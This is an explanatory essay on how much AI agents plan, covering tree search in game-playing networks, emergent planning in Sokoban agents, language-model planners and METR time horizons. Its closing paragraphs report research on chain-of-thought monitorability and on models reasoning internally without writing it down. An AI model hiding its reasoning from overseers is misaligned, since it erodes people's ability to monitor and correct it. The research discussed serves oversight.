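This is good evidence that a simple algorithm can be enough, but not that a short horizon can be. The crude rule tries only one action deliberately, then acts at random until the game ends. The agent also needs either a simulator or a great deal of experience to calculate the averages. The environments are mostly games, some of which the researchers cut short to keep the number of states manageable, so the rule could solve more or less than two thirds of everyday tasks.

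### What makes lookahead worthwhile

Five features of a task or an agent tend to make looking further ahead more valuable, though each has exceptions:

| Feature | Why looking ahead helps | When it helps less |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | The agent can't correct a mistake after seeing the result | Its heuristic already recognises dead ends |
| Delayed effects | An action can look good until it is too late to change course | Early results point the same way as later ones |
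| Interacting goals | Progress on one goal can undo or block another | The agent knows a safe order for its goals |
| Opponents | The best move depends on how the opponent responds | One response works against almost anything the opponent does |
| An accurate model | Predictions many steps ahead are good enough to act on | Learned habits already cover the situation |

Looking further ahead helps less when the agent can't see far, when it can easily undo its mistakes, or when the world changes before it finishes planning. It also helps less when every step gives reliable feedback, because a hill-climbing agent can follow that feedback.

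Choosing an action is hardest when actions are irreversible and the agent's model is bad, because the agent needs foresight but can't trust its predictions. Neither a longer plan nor a greedy step is safe then, so it may be better to act on a small scale first. An adviser who doesn't know how wells affect the Moros' pasture could drill one and watch the grass for a few years before drilling more.

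## How much does search add to a trained neural network?

An agent with good enough estimates may not need to look far ahead, and a neural network can learn very good estimates. Researchers can easily measure how much search still adds in board games by having the same trained network play with and without search.

### Learning from its own searches

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for every move, and an estimate v of who will win, which serves as a heuristic. The estimate runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

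A Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. For each move in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions that followed. It then runs many simulations:

1. From the present position, keep following the move with the highest Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).
2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree, add it and run the network on it.
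3. For every move along the path, add 1 to N and include the new value in the average Q.

U is higher for moves that have a high probability from the network and few visits. Suppose there are two moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Leaving out the scaling factor, the first simulation tries A. If the resulting position is worth −0.2, the total for A drops to −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and the second simulation tries B. If that position is worth 0.4, the total for B is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the third simulation explores B further. The search has then visited B twice and A once, although the network gave A the higher probability.

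AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training and turned the visit counts into probabilities π for choosing its move. It also used them to train the network, by adjusting the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty that discourages overfitting. Here z is the result of the game, 1 or −1, and p(a) is the network's probability for move a. In the example, training would push the probability of B from 0.4 towards 2/3. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better targets, so that in the words of DeepMind (2017), the company behind the program, it "becomes its own teacher". Soar also stores the results of searches, as rules, but training a network changes its output for positions it has never met as well.

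After three hours of training, the program greedily captured stones, like a human beginner. After 70 hours, it fought several battles at once. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long forced sequences of captures that people learn early.

### The gap with and without search

A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 Elo with search. When it played the move its network rated highest, without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. If the formula still holds for a gap as large as 2,130 points, the program with search would lose about one game in 200,000 to the network alone.

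The gap is smaller in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, held a tournament that included AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. Each program played in three ways:

| Program | Network's favourite move | Best-looking next position | Search with 400 simulations |
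|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The middle column shows hill-climbing with a learned heuristic. This method plays good chess, but by the Elo formula it would score only about 6 or 7% against the same program with search. The search isn't very large. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so 400 simulations run the network about 13 times as often as hill-climbing does.

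Another program, ChessLFM, gains about 310 points from search but takes 30 times as long per move, according to *CHSM8* (2026). A good network also makes each step of search more useful. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, while examining 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

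### Is search more useful in training or in play?

AlphaZero needs the exact rules of its game. Its successor, MuZero, learns its own model of the game and searches with that, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The model predicts only what matters for choosing actions, such as future rewards, rather than what the board or screen will look like.

MuZero searches both to train its network and to choose actions. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied these uses separately by switching each off in turn. They tested eight tasks: Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three video games and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the performance of an untrained network and 100 is that of full MuZero.

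| Where the agent uses deeper search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, though it looks one step ahead to compute training targets | 46.7 |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| During training and also when tested | 100 |

Search helps mostly during training, when it produces better targets for the network and leads the agent into more useful situations to learn from. After training, the agent can usually stop searching and lose little. Only Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search at test time.

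The search could also be shallow. Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the tree during training, and this made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results, though deeper trees were better. In Minipacman, a simple maze game with ghosts, deeper trees made the agent worse. This is good evidence that a short horizon is often enough. But at the end of each short search, the agent relied on a value estimate it had learned from thousands of longer games, so it still took into account what might happen beyond the steps it searched.

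Plain hill-climbing did badly in one experiment. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which examines all the nearest situations before any further ones, and performance fell sharply. Sokoban offers five actions at each step, so a breadth-first search of five situations predicts the result of each action and takes the one with the highest value, as a hill-climber would. Even with a perfect simulator, this agent did much worse than one that followed the learned policy without any search.

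This is probably because the agent had rarely tried bad actions, so its value estimates for their results were unreliable. A hill-climber compares every action and can easily pick one whose value the network has overestimated. MuZero's normal search mostly avoids bad actions because the policy gives them low probabilities. A hill-climber's heuristic therefore has to be accurate for bad actions as well as good ones.

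Hamrick and colleagues tested search in unfamiliar situations, where people often expect planning to help most. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the agent's own model helped very slightly, and too much of it made the results worse. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but the agents still did far worse than they would have if trained directly on the new mazes.

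Hamrick and colleagues also conclude that popular benchmarks may not require much reasoning, since search adds so little when the agent acts. They tested one task at a time, and the tasks were mostly predictable and fully visible. A household robot that meets new tasks every day might gain more from search than these agents did.

### What training costs and what search costs

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to make up for less search in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then had them play with different amounts of search.

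On the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much computation played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search computation. This trade-off held until the search was reduced to a single evaluation.

Suppose training an agent costs $1,000 and its search costs 15 cents a move. An equally strong agent could cost $10,000 to train and 1 cent a move to run. The extra $9,000 saves 14 cents a move, so it pays for itself after about 64,000 moves. Increasing the training budget tenfold again would cost another $90,000 and save less than a cent a move, so it would pay off only after nearly ten million moves. More training is therefore the better investment for a program that plays all day, while search is better for an agent that faces a kind of problem only a few times.

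Jones had thought of computation during play as much "cheaper" than computation during training, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He suggests that the key difference is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the agent's moves in every position it might meet. Training also used a search of 64 positions for every move, so even an agent that plays Hex without searching was trained with a great deal of search.

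The measured rate comes from one game on small boards, where Jones's best agents played about as well as a perfect player. Jones found that the computation needed to reach perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that growth continued, perfect play on a 13 × 13 board would take about 2,400 times as much computation as on a 9 × 9 board. Training can do the computation for planning in advance, but hard problems still require a lot of it.

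### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a program could play chess through training alone. They took 10 million games that people had played online, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds on each move. This gave 15.3 billion labels, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict the labels. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

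The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which the paper calls grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Hardly any of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorisation can't explain this score.

So a hill-climber can play very good chess if its heuristic is good enough. But Stockfish did the planning for this one before the games began, using a great deal of computation to label the training data.

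The heuristic also had a plateau, because Stockfish's label was 100% for every position with a forced checkmate, however many moves away. The network therefore couldn't tell a quick win from a slow one, and the program sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. When the top five moves all looked almost certain to win, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them, so the program did use a search engine in those positions.

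The "grandmaster" label may overstate the network's strength, since it was rated only 2299 against other programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that online ratings run well above ordinary tournament ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

Newer networks play better and need less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network rated 2374 when it plays its top-ranked move and 2466 when it compares the positions that every legal move leads to. Ruoss and colleagues' network is rated 2299 on the same scale. Playing the top-ranked move takes less than a fiftieth of the computation that the older network needs. But the training data again came from a search engine, an earlier version of Leela that examined about 600 positions for each move. The new network also makes Leela stronger, and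 with search it beat Stockfish in several major computer tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues trained the new network further without a searching teacher, by letting it play against itself with no search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly. The extra training was short, so longer training might help more. For now, the strongest chess programs all search, and the strongest networks that play without search have learned from programs that use it.

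### Is there a search inside the network?

A network that plays without a search program might still examine future moves internally. Transformers process a position in many layers, each building on the last, and could use them to follow a line of play. Miłosz and colleagues cite 2024 evidence from Erik Jenner and others that one of Leela's networks represents good moves it may play later in the game.

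*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) examines which internal features of a Leela network affect the probability it gives each move. The network handled different candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 29% and another move 36%, apparently because it gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving a single pawn. A program that looked one move ahead and checked the rules would have found the checkmate, so the network's internal computation isn't a reliable search of even the nearest moves.

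The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning alone, without a model of the game, a search procedure or a teacher. The network runs its three layers three times before each action and keeps a memory from one action to the next. It solved 99% of ordinary levels not seen in training.

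Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with new arrangements, learn from little data, and do better with more computing time. To test the last of these, they made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It received no new information during the wait, but it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this benefit appears early in training. On the hardest levels, a larger version of the network solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in ten hours.

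This behaviour suggests planning but doesn't prove it, since extra time could help in some other way.

### Reading and changing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside the network. Each layer of their network holds 32 numbers for each square of the board. They recorded these numbers during 3,000 games and noted whether the agent later pushed a box off each square, and in which direction. They then fitted a probe to predict this from the numbers. The probe multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, using a separate set of weights for each possible answer: up, down, left, right or never.

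The probes predicted later pushes well in new games. To check whether probes could work out the pushes from the board itself, Bush and colleagues also trained some on the board alone, and those did much worse. The predicted pushes, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

They could then watch a plan develop. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network started with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The predicted plans also became more accurate while the agent waited.

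A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the network's plan to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. To make the network represent "never" at a square, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the 32 numbers there. They built levels with a short route and a long one, wrote "never" along the short route and pointed the agent towards the long one. The edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size with random weights.

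| Layer changed | Agent took the long route | With random weights | Agent pushed a box along the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on the plans. The evidence about how it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples that Bush and colleagues inspected by eye.

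Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar network and worked out much of its mechanism. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers didn't need probes, because many channels stand for a direction. A high number in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when it reaches that square.

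The network builds a route as follows:

1. It puts high numbers next to boxes and targets, which start the routes.
2. Fixed weights copy a high number in the "right" channel to the next square on the right, which extends the route. Other weights extend routes backwards from the targets or turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the route and erase it, so another route can take over.
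4. Where two directions compete for a square, each reduces the other until only the stronger remains.

The weights for extending a route contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The third step has much the same effect as backtracking in an ordinary search, which a strict hill-climber can't do.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the network had stored from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 channels that seemed to hold plans reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. Erasing it from only 37 of the plan channels, to match that number, still reduced the share by 41.3%. The researchers also made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. That result would be hard to explain if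 the network had merely learned a long list of responses.

Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because both are grids in which each square mainly affects its neighbours. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple Pac-Man game, but they say it is still unknown whether networks in general learn to plan in other environments.

### What "no planner" can mean

A robot such as Tooth, the coffee-cup collector, has "no planner" in the sense that nothing in it predicts the future, but for a trained network the phrase may only mean that nobody wrote a planner. Ruoss and colleagues' program contains no planner of its own, but it learned from the results of 24 years' worth of searching by Stockfish. The Sokoban network developed its own planner without learning from another program's searches.

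Search makes it easier to adapt when conditions change. If a rule of chess changed, Stockfish's programmers could update the rules its search uses, and it would start finding good moves at once, although its estimates would be less accurate. A network that only stores estimates would need new labels and more training. The Sokoban network is somewhere in between. Bush and colleagues found that it could revise its plan when walls appeared or disappeared, but its knowledge of how boxes move is stored in its weights.

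A network with a fixed number of layers also does the same amount of computation on easy and hard positions. The Sokoban network partly avoids this limit by keeping its plan in memory and improving it between actions.

These results support the Psi hypothesis as a claim about the moment of action, since an agent with good learned estimates can often act well with little or no search. They don't show that the planning problems are simple. The agents needed millions of games, and the successful ones usually searched during those games or learned from a program that did. An animal might get its estimates in a similar way, from evolution and its own experience, but then any comparison between simple and elaborate planners should include how much learning that took.

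Planners that develop in training also raise a safety question, because their preferences may differ slightly from the ones a programmer would have given them. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent lost points for every step it took, but the channels that hold its plans don't record how long a route is. It prefers short routes only because they usually connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

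## How do language-model agents plan, and how well?

A large language model is another trained network for which nobody wrote a planner. It learns from text and, in recent models, also from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A language-model agent puts such a model in a loop:

1. A program around the model gives it the task, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
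2. The model writes out some reasoning and then requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. They repeat this until the model declares the task finished or the budget runs out.

Researchers call the basic method these agents use to plan ReAct, short for "reason and act". Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a web shop charges some customers twice. The agent reads the payment code, writes that the fault is probably in the part that retries failed payments, changes that part and runs the tests. One test still fails, and its output shows two orders with the same number. The agent drops its first explanation and looks at how the shop numbers its orders.

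Nothing in this loop determines how far ahead the agent looks. The model may choose its next action out of something like habit, without predicting anything. It may also write a ten-step plan, find that step four would delete a file that step seven needs, and reorder the steps before acting. When it plans this way, the operators, the world model, the heuristic and the search are all in the model's text or inside its network, and it may use them on one task and not on the next. Seeing the result of every action also lets the agent recover from many mistakes if it can undo them, as a coding agent can by restoring an old version of a file, but not from irreversible ones such as sending a wrong email.

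### What the loop lacks

Fan and Lan compared older architectures with language-model agents one mechanism at a time. Agents that use a library of plans, such as PRS, belong to a tradition called belief–desire–intention, or BDI, in which an agent commits itself to an intention and keeps it until some stated condition releases it. Four of the comparisons matter most for planning:

| Older mechanism | What language-model agents have | What is still missing |
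|---|---|---|
| Soar opens a separate workspace when it gets stuck, and stores the answer as a rule | Systems that classify errors, reverse their steps or learn from failures | One system that does all of this together |
| ACT-R ties the speed of remembering to past use, and the choice of action to past success | Learned rules for what to store, retrieve and discard | A single calculation covering memory and action |
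| BDI agents keep an intention until a stated condition releases it | Records of intentions, and ways to revise a plan | General rules for when to continue, suspend or abandon a goal |
| MIDCA diagnoses its own reasoning and can change its method during a task | Programs that improve an agent's workflow between attempts | The power to replace a failing method mid-task |

To see why the first row matters, suppose an agent is publishing a website and the upload fails because a password has expired. Soar would treat this as an impasse, work on it in a substate, and return to the upload with an answer. A language-model agent finds the error message at the end of the same record that holds everything else. It may well guess the cause, but it may also start rewriting a working upload script. Fan and Lan warn that a repair can change things before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis, and that a lesson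 the agent saves may leave out the conditions that make it safe to reuse. For example, the lesson "when an upload fails, renew the password" would not help if the next failure came from a full disk.

Plans written in ordinary language are also less stable than Strips operators. Rob's "pick up coffee" always has the same conditions and effects, but a model may interpret a note such as "sort out the settings first" differently twenty steps later. The review cites research on agents that drift away from their goal and on agents that fail in the opposite way, by settling too early on an approach that is consistent but wrong. A BDI agent's explicit commitments address drift but could make it more likely to settle too early.

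Specialised systems have already filled some gaps. GraSP, for example, arranges learned skills in a graph that gives each skill's preconditions and effects, much as a classical planner would. It checks every step, tries a limited number of local repairs, and replans the whole task if they fail. When its confidence in its skills is low, it falls back on the ordinary loop. Fan and Lan first listed six combinations of mechanisms that seemed to be missing, then removed one because GraSP already had it.

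One person did all the coding for the comparison, and the review doesn't claim that the older mechanisms would make agents perform better. A missing mechanism is therefore a reason to test whether adding it helps, but it doesn't show that agents fail because they lack it.

### From five blocks to hundreds

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. An exhaustive search can solve its block-stacking problems almost instantly, since five blocks can stand in only 501 arrangements. In a companion study by the same group, GPT-4, then the best model, produced a correct plan only about 12% of the time on average. It did even worse when the researchers gave the actions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues published a position paper whose title says that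 language models "can't plan, but can help planning".

Later in 2024, Valmeekam's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved nearly all the ordinary block problems and about half of the renamed ones. Researchers still use PlanBench. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), for example, includes 500 of its ordinary block problems and 93 renamed ones, but problems this small no longer distinguish between strong models.

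Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much larger problems in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the tasks in training. The largest block-stacking task had 477 blocks. Each model got the operators, the starting state and the goal in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and had one attempt to write a complete plan without tools. A checking program followed the plan step by step and rejected it if any action was impossible.

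For comparison, the researchers ran LAMA, a strong classical planner from 2010, on one processor core for up to 30 minutes per task. They stopped it at its first plan because any valid plan counted. They also ran every task again with all names replaced by random strings.

| Solver | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
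| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, added in 2026 | 245 | 231 |

The last row comes from the paper's 2026 version, which Corrêa and colleagues retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A general-purpose model without a planning program now solves more of these tasks than LAMA does, even when the names in them are meaningless. Some valid plans from the 2025 models had more than 500 steps.

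The totals don't show how much results varied between domains. GPT-5 drew level with LAMA because it did much better in two of them. It solved 38 tasks to LAMA's 18 in Childsnack, which is about serving sandwiches to children with allergies, and all 45 tasks to LAMA's 15 in Spanner. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122.

Spanner shows what a model can gain from understanding a task. A worker walks down a one-way path to a gate, where there are loose nuts to tighten, and each spanner along the path works only once. A planner that ignores what actions undo treats one spanner as enough for every nut, so its estimate gives no reason to pick up a second. The worker then reaches the gate without enough spanners and can't go back for more. This is probably why LAMA did so badly. A person would see at once that the worker should collect every spanner on the way, and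 GPT-5 apparently inferred this too.

Collecting every spanner is a general policy, so following it takes almost no search. The enormous block tasks also have a simple general policy, which the models' training data probably describes. So the scores show that models can produce long, correct plans, but not that they search well.

The models also use far more computing power than LAMA, which needed one core and eight gigabytes of memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than a thousand gigabytes. GPT-5's 720 attempts cost about $100, or 14 cents each.

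### What random names test

Researchers call this replacement of names obfuscation. In the normal version of block stacking, an operator called "unstack" requires that one block is on another, that nothing is on top of the upper block, and that the robot's hand is empty. In the obfuscated version, the operator might be called "xk41" and require "r7", "q2" and "w9". The possible moves and the shortest plans are the same, so LAMA's result can't change.

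When the names in a planning task are replaced with meaningless ones, a language model can no longer use what the words mean. From the word "truck", it can infer that the object carries things and is in one place at a time, and the word may also help it recall solutions from its training data. The drop in score measures how much the model relied on names. DeepSeek R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer.

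A model whose score drops only slightly when names are replaced with random strings may still not be searching. It could work out from the pattern of conditions and effects that "xk41" lifts a block, then apply a rule it remembers. Even a model that can plan might show a large drop, since most people would also do worse if someone described their kitchen in random strings. The test is useful for isolating the knowledge a model gets from names, but it doesn't explain what else the model is doing.

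Meaningful names can even mislead a planner. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random names in four of the eight domains, solving 28 block-stacking tasks instead of 21 and 39 Spanner tasks instead of 30. Some of this could be luck, since it had only one attempt per task. But people in Beckmann's experiment also learned more about a set of equations when it was presented as an unlabelled machine than when it was presented as a cherry tree.

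Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly the same score on the obfuscated tasks as on the normal ones, but it wrote much more reasoning for the obfuscated tasks it solved. We would expect this if a good representation of a task reduces the search needed to solve it.

### Writing the heuristic instead of the plan

A language model can also help a classical planner, whose search then guarantees that every step of the plan is possible. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had models write the heuristic, a short Python program that estimates how far any state in a domain is from the goal. They gave a model a description of the domain, example tasks, example heuristics for other domains, and instructions for connecting its code to the planner. They collected several programs for each domain and kept the one that worked best on practice tasks.

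On the domains of the 2023 competition, planners using heuristics written by language models solved more tasks than planners using FF's relaxed-plan estimate. Unlike FF's estimate, each heuristic works in only one domain. Language models are trained on a great deal of text by people who have solved similar problems, so they can write heuristics that draw on those people's experience.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a similar system that uses greedy best-first search. If the heuristic wrongly favours a move, the search takes longer but can still go back and try another. A language model writes the heuristic in Rust, a fast programming language, and takes no further part once the planner starts. The task is also written as a program, so the system can handle some tasks that nobody has expressed in a standard planning language.

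Another approach is to have the model write a program that serves as a general policy for a domain. *GenePlan* (2026) evolves such programs by repeatedly changing candidates and keeping those that produce good plans. A method's score on each task is the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of the method's own plan, so a 25-step plan scores 0.8 if the best known plan takes 20 steps. An unsolved task scores 0. The evolved programs averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the classical planner Fast Downward with half an hour per task, and 0.64 for GPT-4o when it reasoned its way to each plan.

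*GenePlan* used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were already old by 2026. The models had great difficulty writing working programs once meaningful names were removed from the domains. These older models therefore depend on names when they write programs as well as when they write plans.

Sometimes a language model only translates the goal, and a separate planner finds the plan. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected goals that video-game testers had written in everyday language and had six models turn them into formal goals for a planner. Each model was right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors came partly from ambiguous wording and partly from things the formal description couldn't express.

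A planner can catch some bad translations. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a planner checks whether the model's description runs. But if a tester wants a character to reach the castle without losing any health, and the model leaves out the health condition, the planner will find a valid plan for the wrong goal.

### What a time horizon measures

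Formal planning problems list every relevant fact and every possible action, which practical work rarely does. For longer practical tasks, the most widely cited measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks to skilled people and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

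p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, p is the agent's chance of success, and β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. If H is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check.

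METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent plans 27 hours ahead. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would write a little, test it and look things up.

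The horizon also doesn't measure the number of planning steps. Making the same simple change to sixty files and finding a single wrong character might each take a person an hour, so both would count as one-hour tasks, but they require very different amounts of thought. METR does exclude the most obvious padding, since it counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks rather than as one long task. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The agent must keep track of a long process, but it can do so one step at a time.

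The same increase in task length also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could really be about four hours or 23 hours.

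The tasks also have clearer instructions and tests of success than most work, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In the November update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may have struggled on these tasks because they are poor at judging what a good result looks like, which an agent must be able to do before any planner can help it.

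### Bad plans and bad steps

An agent makes a planning error if its plan wouldn't reach the goal even if every step went as intended. It makes an execution error if the plan is sound but the agent carries out a step badly, for example by mistyping a file name or misreading a test result. Most benchmarks record only success or failure, so they don't distinguish between the two. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, a model that found the right way to rebuild a tower but wrote the wrong block's name at step 412 scored the same as a model that found no workable plan.

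Better execution alone can make an agent look like a better planner. Suppose an agent has a correct plan but carries out each step properly only 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles that horizon to 138 steps without any change in its planning. Real agents can often notice and repair a bad step, so the relationship between error rate and horizon is looser, but part of the rapid growth in time horizons may come from fewer mistakes and better repairs.

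Researchers could separate planning errors from execution errors with two tests. They could give an agent a plan known to work and count how often the agent still fails, which would measure execution. They could also have a reliable program or a skilled person carry out the agent's own plan, which would measure planning. The second test is harder to run because an agent in a loop often makes up its plan as it goes, in response to its own results.

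When a model writes a heuristic for a classical planner, failures are easier to trace. The search generates only legal moves, so any failure comes from the heuristic, the task description or the time available.

### One prompt per problem

Mathematics avoids most problems with execution, because a false start on paper does no damage. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that month that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

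Finding a proof is a kind of planning. The known facts are the starting state, the permitted steps of reasoning are the operators, and the theorem is the goal. The number of possible sequences of steps is enormous, and a step that makes the statement look simpler may not lead to a proof. OpenAI's results show that a model can find proofs for research problems without a purpose-built planner, and usually without a person suggesting subgoals.

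A finished proof doesn't show how much the model searched, because it leaves out the dead ends. The number of prompts doesn't show this either. A single prompt can start a very long stretch of reasoning, in which the model tries an approach, finds a gap and goes back. AlphaGo Zero also received one position at a time, but it searched extensively before each move. To find out how much the search mattered, researchers could give the same model the same problems with shorter and shorter limits on its reasoning, and measure how quickly its success rate falls.

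Even a complete transcript might not show all of a model's search, because the model can do some of its reasoning inside the network without writing it down. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

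*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, tried to measure this ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told to start its reply with the final answer and not to plan or check anything. Its estimated time horizon under these conditions was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra scored almost perfectly on ten of the 37 sets of tasks. To get a sensible curve, the analysis added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without them, the estimate for the short-answer tasks was two and a half hours.

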